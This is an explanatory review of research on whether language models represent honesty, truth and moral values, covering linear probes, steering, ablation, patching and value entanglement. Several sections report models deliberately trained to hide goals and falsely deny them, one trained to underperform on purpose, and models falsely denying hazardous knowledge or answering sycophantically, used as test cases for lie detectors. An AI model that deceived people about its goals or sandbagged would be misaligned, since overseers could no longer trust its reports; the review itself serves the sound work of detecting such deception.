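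In another experiment, the researchers looked for directions between these extremes. They used a method called LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes for the other kinds. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own kind but now transferred to only some of the others. In a model of shared directions fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six datasets had the most weight.

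The directions specific to one dataset are the least convincing. A language model wrote most of the false statements, and it may have left patterns in one dataset that aren't in the others, such as a tendency to change the numbers. After several rounds of removal, a probe might rely on such a pattern and have little to do with truth. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain patterns like this.

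They then steered Llama 3.1 8B with the directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the specific directions raised the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered them by about 7%, because it raised the probability of the wrong answer more than it raised that of the right one. These effects were all small, and were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its choice.

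One explanation is that the questions were all factual, while the general direction also contains a part related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may only be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model does. In that case, a probe could find a general truth direction that the model never uses as one. Similarly, a person who sorts letters by country may put all the European ones on the left without having a concept of Europe.

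### Fabrications, exaggerations and omissions

Lies also differ in how they mislead. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of lying and tested them on four situations from an existing benchmark. The table gives results for Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The third column shows results for probes trained on other material, mainly outright fabrications, and the last column shows results for probes trained on the same situation they were tested on.

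| Situation | What the model lies about | Trained elsewhere | Trained on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for instance whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request, multiple choice | Answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harmful request, open question | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

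The last two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the probes in the last column read activations from a follow-up in which the model denies having been deceptive. Even so, the last column's results show that information about these lies was present when other probes missed it. The score of 0.13 means that the probe usually ranked a false denial of dangerous knowledge as more honest than an honest answer. Moustafa and colleagues suspect that deception in such cases is mixed up with refusals and other safety-related behaviour.

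They also trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and one on a mixture. No type of lie was the best training data for every test, and the mixture was never the best. These comparisons had no significance tests, so small differences mean little. The results don't contradict Ying and colleagues' success with mixed training, because the mixture in that study included the kinds of lie used in the tests.

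### When the scores change during a conversation

A direction that covers every kind of statement at the start of a conversation might behave differently ten messages later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, wrong answers began to score higher on this direction than right ones. A direction for ethical questions also reversed.

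The researchers suspected that the direction had tracked which answer was called for, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new direction was robust to opposite-day prompts. They then replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. At the start, the model's activations scored "no" as more factual than "yes" for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). By the end, "yes" scored higher. The same happened in a role-play where the chatbot talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god, although the right answers there are less open to dispute. In both conversations, scores for general questions, such as basic science questions, stayed roughly the same.

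This result could mean that the direction stopped representing truth, or that it still represents what the model treats as true and the conversation changed what that is. In the second case, the model could still have the concept of truth, just as a person still has it after a bad argument convinces her that she is a god. The second reading better fits the stable scores for general questions, because a direction that no longer represented truth should have failed on those too. But the scores also oscillated when the researchers replayed an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. That looks more like the scores following whichever character is speaking than a change in what the model treats as true.

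A story with similar themes had a much weaker effect when it was clearly framed as fiction. The historical personas in Sturgeon and colleagues' study also barely changed the truth scores of the characters' false beliefs. So role-play doesn't always change these scores, and nobody has yet established which features of a conversation do. A probe calibrated on single questions may be misleading late in a long conversation, at least on the topics discussed. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering with the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

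### The same denial, honest and dishonest

The best evidence that probes can transfer to new kinds of lie comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, in which the model either did or didn't say something it had reason to think false. A reader could label almost all of them from the transcript itself or common knowledge. For example, a model might answer a question falsely and then claim to have been accurate. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

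One test used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Each version truthfully denied having some goals and falsely denied having its own. For five of the eight, the main probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and only 0.63 for the last. In another comparison, two versions denied having the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully, and the probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

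When two versions of a model deny the same goal, a probe could tell them apart because their weights differ, without detecting a lie. Comparing denials from a single version rules this out, but those denials are about different goals, so both comparisons are needed. One version also provides evidence that the probe doesn't simply respond to any goal the model has met in training. It was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company and to behave normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but 2% of its denials to free users, although the model had learned about the goal in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona free users talk to may "believe" that it has no such goal.

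They similarly suggest that the version with a score of 0.63, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, may not have believed it had this goal. They found that its score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. The explanation is reasonable, but if a missing belief could excuse any failure, no result could show that the probe was wrong. The explanation therefore needs its own evidence each time, as it had here.

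The probes also did well when models changed their answers after a hint, a test similar to the sycophancy test that earlier probes failed. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. After the hint changed the model's answer, they asked whether it would have given the new answer without help, and had it reply "Yes". For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes scored close to 1. This may be easier than detecting sycophancy itself, because the follow-up question replaces a doubtful case with a plainly false statement. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, every type of probe scored at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

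Some of these probes are far more complex than a direction. The one used on the hidden goals is a small transformer that reads many tokens and six layers at once. It could combine scattered clues that the model never combines, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the model has a single representation of dishonesty. The political questions are better evidence for a single representation, because averages of simple linear probes did well there too. In the hidden-goal test, the model was also asked whether it had responded truthfully. The probability that it would admit to lying separated lies from honest denials about as well as the probe did (a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908). On the ability view of concepts, this is at least as good a sign that the model has the concept as a probe's success is.

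Even these probes cover only part of honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to detect only statements that a model believes are false. Mary's answer about Valentino, which was true but meant to mislead, falls outside their definition, so their results give no reason to think the probes would catch it.

### One concept or a family of them?

A model may have one concept of honesty even if it represents honesty with several partly overlapping directions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the cases of an ordinary concept needn't have anything in common. Board games, card games and ball games are all games. Some have winners, some take skill and some need several players, but he found no feature that all of them share. He compared them to a family whose members have the same nose, walk or temper in various combinations. If honesty is like this, we should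 expect a system that has the concept to have directions that each cover three to six kinds of case.

The comparison with games can be used to excuse too much, because a chain of resemblances could connect lies to jokes, novels and typing errors. Something more than resemblance has to unite the cases. If a thinker has a single concept, learning about one kind of case should affect how she treats the others. Models show some sign of this, since Wang and colleagues' training on confessions about system prompts also made models more honest about ciphers and mathematics. Honesty may also have more of a common core than games do, because most kinds of dishonesty involve saying what one doesn't believe.

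Human concepts also have better and worse examples. In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. People generally rated a story as a clearer case of lying if it had more of these features, and the speaker's belief mattered most. A probe that gives intermediate scores to unclear cases could therefore reflect a concept much like ours. But it is risky to infer much from graded scores, because people grade examples even when a concept has a sharp boundary. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people call 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know every whole number is either odd or even.

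Graded concepts might explain why probes were close to guessing on sycophantic agreement, since people might also hesitate to call it lying. They don't explain the score of 0.13 for false denials of dangerous knowledge. Most people would call such a denial a lie, even if they approved of it, because the model has demonstrated the knowledge it denies having and the user is likely to be misled. The reversed score suggests either that the probe learned something other than dishonesty, or that the model groups these denials with honest answers. The second would be a real difference between the model's concept and ours, which training may have produced by rewarding both honest answers and refusals to help with anything dangerous. The probe trained on the same situation doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it shows only that the model distinguishes the false denials from honest answers,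 not that it represents the difference as one of honesty.

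## Does the model use the representation?

A probe may detect honesty in a model's activations even if that information doesn't affect what the model does. Similarly, a tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information.

Each layer of a language model adds its results to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so by-products of early processing can easily remain in later activations even if the model never uses them. Suppose one number in a toy model's activations is high for honest answers and low for dishonest ones, but every later layer multiplies it by 0. A probe could use this number to classify answers perfectly, yet changing it would have no effect on the output. The number would be a poor candidate for the model's concept of honesty, because a concept should affect what a thinker goes on to think or say.

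### Two standards for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. If half the answers in a set are honest, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen answer is honest. If a probe's average loss on new answers is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of that uncertainty remain once we know the activation. The activations therefore carry at least 0.8 bits of information about honesty.

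The use criterion requires that the model use this information to perform its task. Harding suggests testing this by reducing the information while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, then checking whether the model performs worse.

The last criterion is that the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Perhaps it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but that explanation makes sense only if something in the model can represent a noun as a verb. The equivalent for honesty would be a story in which a con man's lie scores high on the honesty direction. If the direction misrepresents him as honest, the model should treat him as honest, for instance by predicting that he will hand over his letters instead of burning them. If the high score has no such effect, only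 the probe is wrong.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks Harding's criteria depend too much on a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets around the whole city, not just how she made one trip. A direction that a model used only to answer "Did you lie?" could meet the criteria for that task and still play no part when the model judges a witness's honesty. For Yetman, a state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the system's robust behaviour towards that thing.

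Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because accurate representations don't always lead to success or inaccurate ones to failure. A driver who stays on the highways can navigate well with a map that gets everything else wrong. But Harding requires only that a representation could be wrong, and this map is wrong about most of the city.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for a representation that works like belief. A model can meet each condition to varying degrees.

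- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model uses it as a thinker uses beliefs, to decide what to output.

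These conditions matter for honesty because a model without beliefs can't say what it believes. Bürger and colleagues' truth direction did well on accuracy and coherence, since it worked on negated sentences and sentences joined by "and" or "or". Uniformity is more doubtful, because probes trained on simple facts often failed on counting and sycophantic lies.

An honesty direction would have to meet similar conditions. It should correctly classify cases where everyone agrees who lied, and it should classify George the same way when someone rewords his story. It should also work for different kinds of lies, such as lies about money and lies about oneself. However, probes that detected other lies often ranked false denials of dangerous knowledge as honest.

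Accuracy and coherence alone can't identify a belief. For example, a representation of whether a claim is both true and easy to check online would do well on both if researchers tested only well-established facts. Identifying a belief therefore depends largely on whether the model uses the representation, which is hard to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". But changing a belief has no such predictable effect on what a speaker says, because a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

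Herrmann and Levinstein suggest giving the model a task where it clearly needs a particular belief. For example, researchers could push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then ask what to take on a rainy walk. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation. For honesty, they could use a story about a trial, push the model's representation of a witness's testimony towards dishonest, and see whether the jurors stop trusting her.

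### Steering

If steering with an honesty direction makes a model stop lying, the later layers must respond to something in that direction. But steering may change the activations in a way that never occurs in normal use, so the result doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it is honest without steering.

Steering may also work only because it disrupts the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by comparing their steering with steering in a random direction. They gave three models 4,000 trivia questions and allowed them to answer "I don't know". They steered the models towards "unknown" using the difference between their average activations on questions they couldn't answer and on questions they could.

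On questions where a model had given varying wrong answers, steering increased the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points. Steering in a random direction that disturbed unrelated text just as much raised the rate by only 1 to 9 points, so most of the effect came from the chosen direction.

Steering compared less favourably with a random push on questions that a model had answered wrongly at first but correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected between 3% and 11% of these answers, while the random push corrected between 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker think that both pushes only changed answers that had been nearly tied. Without the random push for comparison, steering might have seemed to help the models retrieve facts.

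A direction that changes a model's answers much more than a random one may still not work through the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text made models treat false translations as true, although it classified truth poorly. Steering can also strengthen whichever answer was already more probable. One direction that classified many kinds of truth slightly lowered the odds of correct answers when used for steering.

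### Is the best direction for reading also the best for steering?

Sadeghi and Becker also compared probing and steering directly. They computed a range of directions using the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. The number λ controls how far the direction departs from the difference of averages to allow for the variation in Σ.

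In an earlier toy example, truth shifted activations by (2, 0), while an unrelated feature shifted them by (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Here Δμ is (2, 0) and every entry of Σ is 1, so w points along (1 + λ, −1). As λ approaches 0, w approaches (1, −1), the direction that classified every statement correctly. When λ is very large, w is almost parallel to (1, 0), the direction in which truth shifts activations.

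They tested these directions on three models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA answers and both positive and negative customer reviews. Pushing a model harder along a direction usually has a larger effect, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. The best steering directions were always closer to the difference of averages. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did.

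For sentiment, steering with the best probe direction worked about as well as steering with the difference of averages. Directions between the two worked 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

These results don't imply that a model has one representation for reading and another for acting. In the toy example, truth has a single effect on activations, and the best probe points in a different direction only to cancel out the unrelated feature. A probe direction that steers poorly is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Researchers should try steering with the difference of averages before concluding that it doesn't.

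### Removing a direction

Researchers can also remove a direction from every activation and see what the model can no longer do. If it stops recognising liars in stories, it may have needed information about honesty along that direction.

If a model makes mistakes after an edit removes a representation, it may have needed other information that the edit damaged, rather than the representation itself. In one of Harding's examples, a model has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" or "wave". It needs the information that "man" is singular and that "man", not "children", is the subject. An edit meant to remove the singular might also damage the information about the subject, and either loss could cause a mistake. Similarly, an honesty direction may carry information about formality or following instructions. Researchers therefore need to check that probes for other information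 still work after the edit.

Conversely, removing a direction may have no effect because the model stores the same information elsewhere. Boxo and colleagues found that a model can encode deception along many directions, so removing only one would be weak evidence about whether the model uses that information.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, removed smaller pieces of a model's computation. They used a tool that breaks each layer's computation into many simple features, and traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token. These can differ. For example, a model might have to process a toxic quotation in a harassment report even though the correct next word is the neutral "removed".

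The table shows the effect of removing three kinds of features from a small model, Gemma 2 2B: those that supported only the probe, those that supported only the next token, and those that supported both.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only the probe's | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
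| Only the next token's | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

More than half of the toxicity score depended on features that the researchers could remove without changing the model's next token. The truth score depended mostly on features that also supported the next token. This might mean the model uses information about truth more directly. But the researchers chose these shared features partly because they affected the next token, so it isn't surprising that removing them often changed it.

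A model might also use information about toxicity or truth several sentences later, which a test of the next token would miss. In the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features that supported only the truth probe didn't change the probe's score, so the method may not have found what the probe depended on.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching, which means swapping activations, shows where in a model a difference between two inputs has its effect. For example, researchers could test a model on two versions of a story in which George says there are weapons, with the difference being whether he has already read a report that there are none.

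1. Run the model on the story where George hasn't read the report, ask whether he was honest, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the story where he has read the report, and ask the same question.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same place in the first story.
4. Check whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

The model produced the replacement value itself, so that value is less likely to be abnormal than the result of a strong push. If the answer changes, the activation carries some difference between the stories that affects the answer. That difference may not be honesty, because an activation at the words "had read the report" could change the answer just by carrying the information that George had read it. The evidence for a representation of honesty would be stronger if the same swap worked between many different stories, including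 ones without reports.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether the parts of a model that cause its answers are also the ones that represent a concept the same way across formats. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and seven concepts, such as "opposite" and "cause". Each concept appeared in English questions, questions with answers in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

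To find which parts of a model cause its answers, the researchers gave models examples such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by "clean". They then broke the pattern by replacing "hot" with "house" and "big" with "eagle". They averaged the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, across runs with intact patterns. Then they inserted this average into the run with the broken pattern and measured how much it raised the probability of "dirty".

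They separately ranked the heads by how consistently a head's outputs were more alike for prompts about the same concept than for prompts about different concepts, regardless of format. Depending on the model, only 0 to 4 heads were in the top 20 of both rankings.

Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking and used the sums to steer the model. In one test, a prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they steered towards "opposite".

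| Source of the steering vector | Heads that cause answers | Heads that are stable across formats |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The heads that cause answers evidently carry information about the format as well as the concept. The stable heads had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they may strengthen something the model is already processing. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the stable heads might detect a concept that the other heads then use, or might just be a backup.

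The seven concepts didn't include honesty, and the researchers looked for heads that were stable for all seven, so they could have missed heads that specialise in one. The results are still a reason for caution about the case for an honesty direction. That case combines evidence that directions work across languages with evidence that they change behaviour, and the two kinds of evidence could be about different parts of the model. Scherbakov and colleagues' story vectors worked across languages and changed behaviour, but steering a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

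### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Researchers can swap only the component of an activation along a chosen direction, to avoid transferring every difference between two inputs. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a swap can change a model's answer even when the model normally uses nothing along that direction.

Suppose an honest answer produces the activation (1, 0, 1) and a dishonest one produces (0, 0, 0). The later layers compute 2 × the second number + the third, and classify an answer as honest if the result is 1. They don't use the first number, and the second is always 0 in normal use, so the model distinguishes honest from dishonest answers only by the third.

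Now suppose researchers choose the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third number. The honest activation has a component of (0.5, 0.5, 0) along it, and the dishonest activation has a component of (0, 0, 0). Swapping the honest component into the dishonest run gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the later layers compute 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. So the model classifies the dishonest answer as honest, as it would if the researchers had chosen the right direction.

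The swap works because the first number differs between the two runs, and the chosen direction turns half of that difference into a change in the second number, which activates a dormant pathway. Swapping either of the first two numbers alone would do nothing, because the later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Testing the parts of a direction separately can therefore expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues found real examples in GPT-2, a small language model, after searching for the direction that made the swap work best.

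Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the examples partly to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The toy model shows that the problem can happen, so the dispute is mainly about how common it is. The risk of an illusion is probably greater when researchers search for a direction that changes the answer than when they compute one from averages.

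### Can a flexible mapping find any algorithm?

Some researchers try to show that a model carries out a whole algorithm, not just that it uses one direction. For example, an algorithm for judging honesty could store whether a speaker believes a statement and whether he means to mislead, then answer "honest" only if he believes it and doesn't mean to mislead. The researchers pair each of these variables with some part of the model's activations.

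To test the mapping, researchers take a variable's value from one case and put it into another. George believes his statement and doesn't mean to mislead. If they replace his belief with the disbelief of Ibbieta, the prisoner who lied to his guards, the algorithm outputs "not honest". They make the same replacement in the corresponding part of the model's activations and check whether the model also outputs "not honest". If the model and the algorithm agree after every such replacement, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the model.

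In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this is almost always possible if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Their proof assumes, roughly, that each input produces a different activation and that some activation would produce each possible output. The mapping can then work like a look-up table. It assigns each activation whatever values the algorithm's variables should have, and translates each swap into an activation that happens to produce the right answer. This result resembles Newman's objection to bare structure.

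The researchers also tested language models with random weights on the task of working out which of two people receives something. These models couldn't do the task, yet flexible mappings made them agree with the correct algorithm after 100% of swaps. The agreement evidently came from the mappings, since the models had learned nothing.

The usual reply is that researchers should allow only simple mappings, especially linear ones. A direction is a simple linear mapping, so the proof doesn't undermine ordinary steering experiments. But the restriction is arbitrary unless researchers have some reason to think that a model stores honesty linearly.

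One reason to use linear probes is that the components of each layer start by multiplying activations by tables of weights, so they can pick up a linear feature in one step. Harding restricts probes to plausible stand-ins for how the rest of the model decodes the information, and suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary. She treats both suggestions as provisional and leaves open which probes are good stand-ins. A later layer can combine several features in a non-linear way, so a linear probe may miss something the model does use.

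Another reason is that linear directions have often worked. This is some evidence, but researchers have mostly looked for linear directions and might have found other kinds of representation if they had searched as hard for them.

Usefulness could also justify a restriction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain, and researchers might likewise choose one mapping to detect lies and another to understand how a model generalises. This is sensible for practical work, but makes it harder to say that a model simply has or lacks a representation of honesty.

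The experiment with random weights suggests a more objective check, which is to apply the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the model. If the mapping finds the algorithm for honesty there too, finding it in the trained model is no evidence that the model learned it. If the mapping succeeds only in the trained model, training must have made some difference, but researchers would still have to test whether that difference concerns honesty or something that usually accompanies it.

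## Do models keep moral goodness and other values apart as people do?

People call deeds, sentences and watches good without confusing moral, grammatical and economic value. They don't think a watch is worth less because a criminal is nearby. If a teacher marked down the grammar of a confession because the crime was cruel, we would doubt that he had a clear concept of grammar. Researchers can test language models for the same kind of confusion. A model that confuses such different values might also confuse honesty with other things people approve of.

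### Crimes in good English

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about actions that range from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They made four versions of each, ranging from grammatically correct to having at least four errors, so the morality of an action was unrelated to the grammar of the sentence. A second set of 68 sentences describes the same actions but adds an irrelevant object. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

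Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The correlation between the groups' average ratings was only 0.05, so people kept morality and grammar apart. The study compared the models' ratings with these averages. For economic value, it used retail prices instead of people's ratings, so that part of the study doesn't show whether people would ignore morality when judging prices.

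The table gives correlations for some of the models. A model that judged grammar as people do would score near 1 in the second column and near 0.05 in the third.

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices (log scale) | Price ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
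| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is correct. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains a small error. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but grammar and price hardly affected any chat model's moral ratings, which all had a correlation of at least 0.91 with people's.

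Several models passed both tests. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had the worst confusion about grammar, and Kimi K2.5, an open one, had none, although Cho and colleagues describe the confusion as largely a problem of open models. Size doesn't explain it either, since the number of parameters barely correlated with the effect on grammar (0.03). Models from the same family tended to behave alike, so the cause is more likely something in their training. The strongest models tested did well, so today's leading models probably don't make these mistakes, at least in their answers.

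Because immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both be unusual text, the researchers matched the versions for how predictable they were. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40. The price results are harder to interpret because some sentences mention two things with a price. In one, the narrator sells counterfeit cancer medicine next to a wall clock, and a model might rate the medicine instead of the clock. Most of the sentences with a second priced item are immoral ones, so this could account for some of their low price ratings.

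### Do the activations mix them too?

Cho and colleagues computed a direction for each of the three values by subtracting one average from another. For morality they used 48 very good and 48 very bad actions, for grammar correct and incorrect versions of everyday sentences, and for economic value objects such as a private island and a paper aeroplane. The directions worked on new examples and didn't track irrelevant scales such as the size of animals.

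In Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 sentences' scores along the moral and grammar directions correlated most strongly at layer 21, at 0.75. As in the ratings, morality affected the grammar scores but grammar didn't affect the moral ones. A confounder in the training examples, which many honesty probes pick up, is unlikely to explain these results, because the examples for the grammar direction were sentences like "I go to the store everyday", with hardly any moral content. The model itself seems to encode the two kinds of goodness partly along the same direction.

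The results for economic value were less consistent. Scores along the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 but at −0.80 in layer 17. Qwen2.5 7B gave higher prices to objects in morally better sentences, which fits the positive correlation but not the negative one.

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so Cho and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. Scores along the grammar direction correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.68 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that the companies' chat models may have a similar overlap between grammar and morality. This is weak evidence, because the embedding models are separate products. The grammar directions also barely tracked grammar in these models (0.14 and −0.09), so the method may have failed to find how they represent grammar.

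### Reversing the moral direction

To test whether the overlap affects the ratings, the researchers first removed the moral direction from the activations at one layer. This didn't reliably change even the moral ratings, so they subtracted the component along the direction twice, which reverses its sign. With the earlier toy activation (2, 1) and direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives (−0.4, −2.2) and changes the component from 2.0 to −2.0.

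In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Two other models gave similar results, and ratings of things like animal size didn't change consistently. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the judgements of grammar and price.

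It is less clear why reversing the moral score should help. If a grammar rating included a share of that score, the reversal should make cruel sentences seem too grammatical. Perhaps the reversal cancelled out moral information the model still carried elsewhere, but the experiment didn't test this.

Models without post-training also showed the overlap, so training on human approval can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary text, where people use "good" and similar words for every kind of value. People also use these words for honesty.

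### Care, loyalty and other moral foundations

Psychologists also distinguish kinds of moral goodness. According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, moral judgements draw on separate concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A later version adds liberty. The theory groups care and fairness together because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together because they bind communities. In rival theories, all moral judgements are really about harm.

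Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of the five foundations by averaging a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracting the average for scenarios about social conventions. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than non-moral ones.

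The first version of the study, from January 2026, covered two models and concluded that they encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment". A revised version covers 14 models, and its results suggest a much looser match. Across the seven models without post-training, the median AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, even though the researchers had kept only posts with a single, confident label. A direction for morality in general could also pass this test, because the test compares moral posts with non-moral ones.

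Moral foundations theory puts care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. The results don't fit this grouping. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, but sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12.

Yu and colleagues also steered models during a questionnaire about moral values. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards care raised the care score almost six times as much as equally strong steering towards authority raised the authority score. The researchers think post-training may make obedience part of what the model treats as normal, so subtracting social conventions also removes much of authority.

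Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (August 2026) reported training one probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, on three models from the OLMo family. The training examples paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probes' directions would have cosine similarities near 1 if a model had only a general detector for morality, and near 0 if it treated the foundations as unrelated. In the smallest model the average was about 0.26, so the directions were distinct but related.

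Directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average similarity of only 0.013. But this average depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences, and it rose to 0.53 when the non-moral concepts shared one pool of them. The moral directions might also share an emotional charge rather than anything moral, a possibility Reblitz-Richardson leaves open.

The study found no sign of the theory's two groups, but the test was too weak to rule them out. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the predicted split had a 1 in 10 chance of fitting best by luck. In the smallest model, the predicted split never ranked above fourth. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

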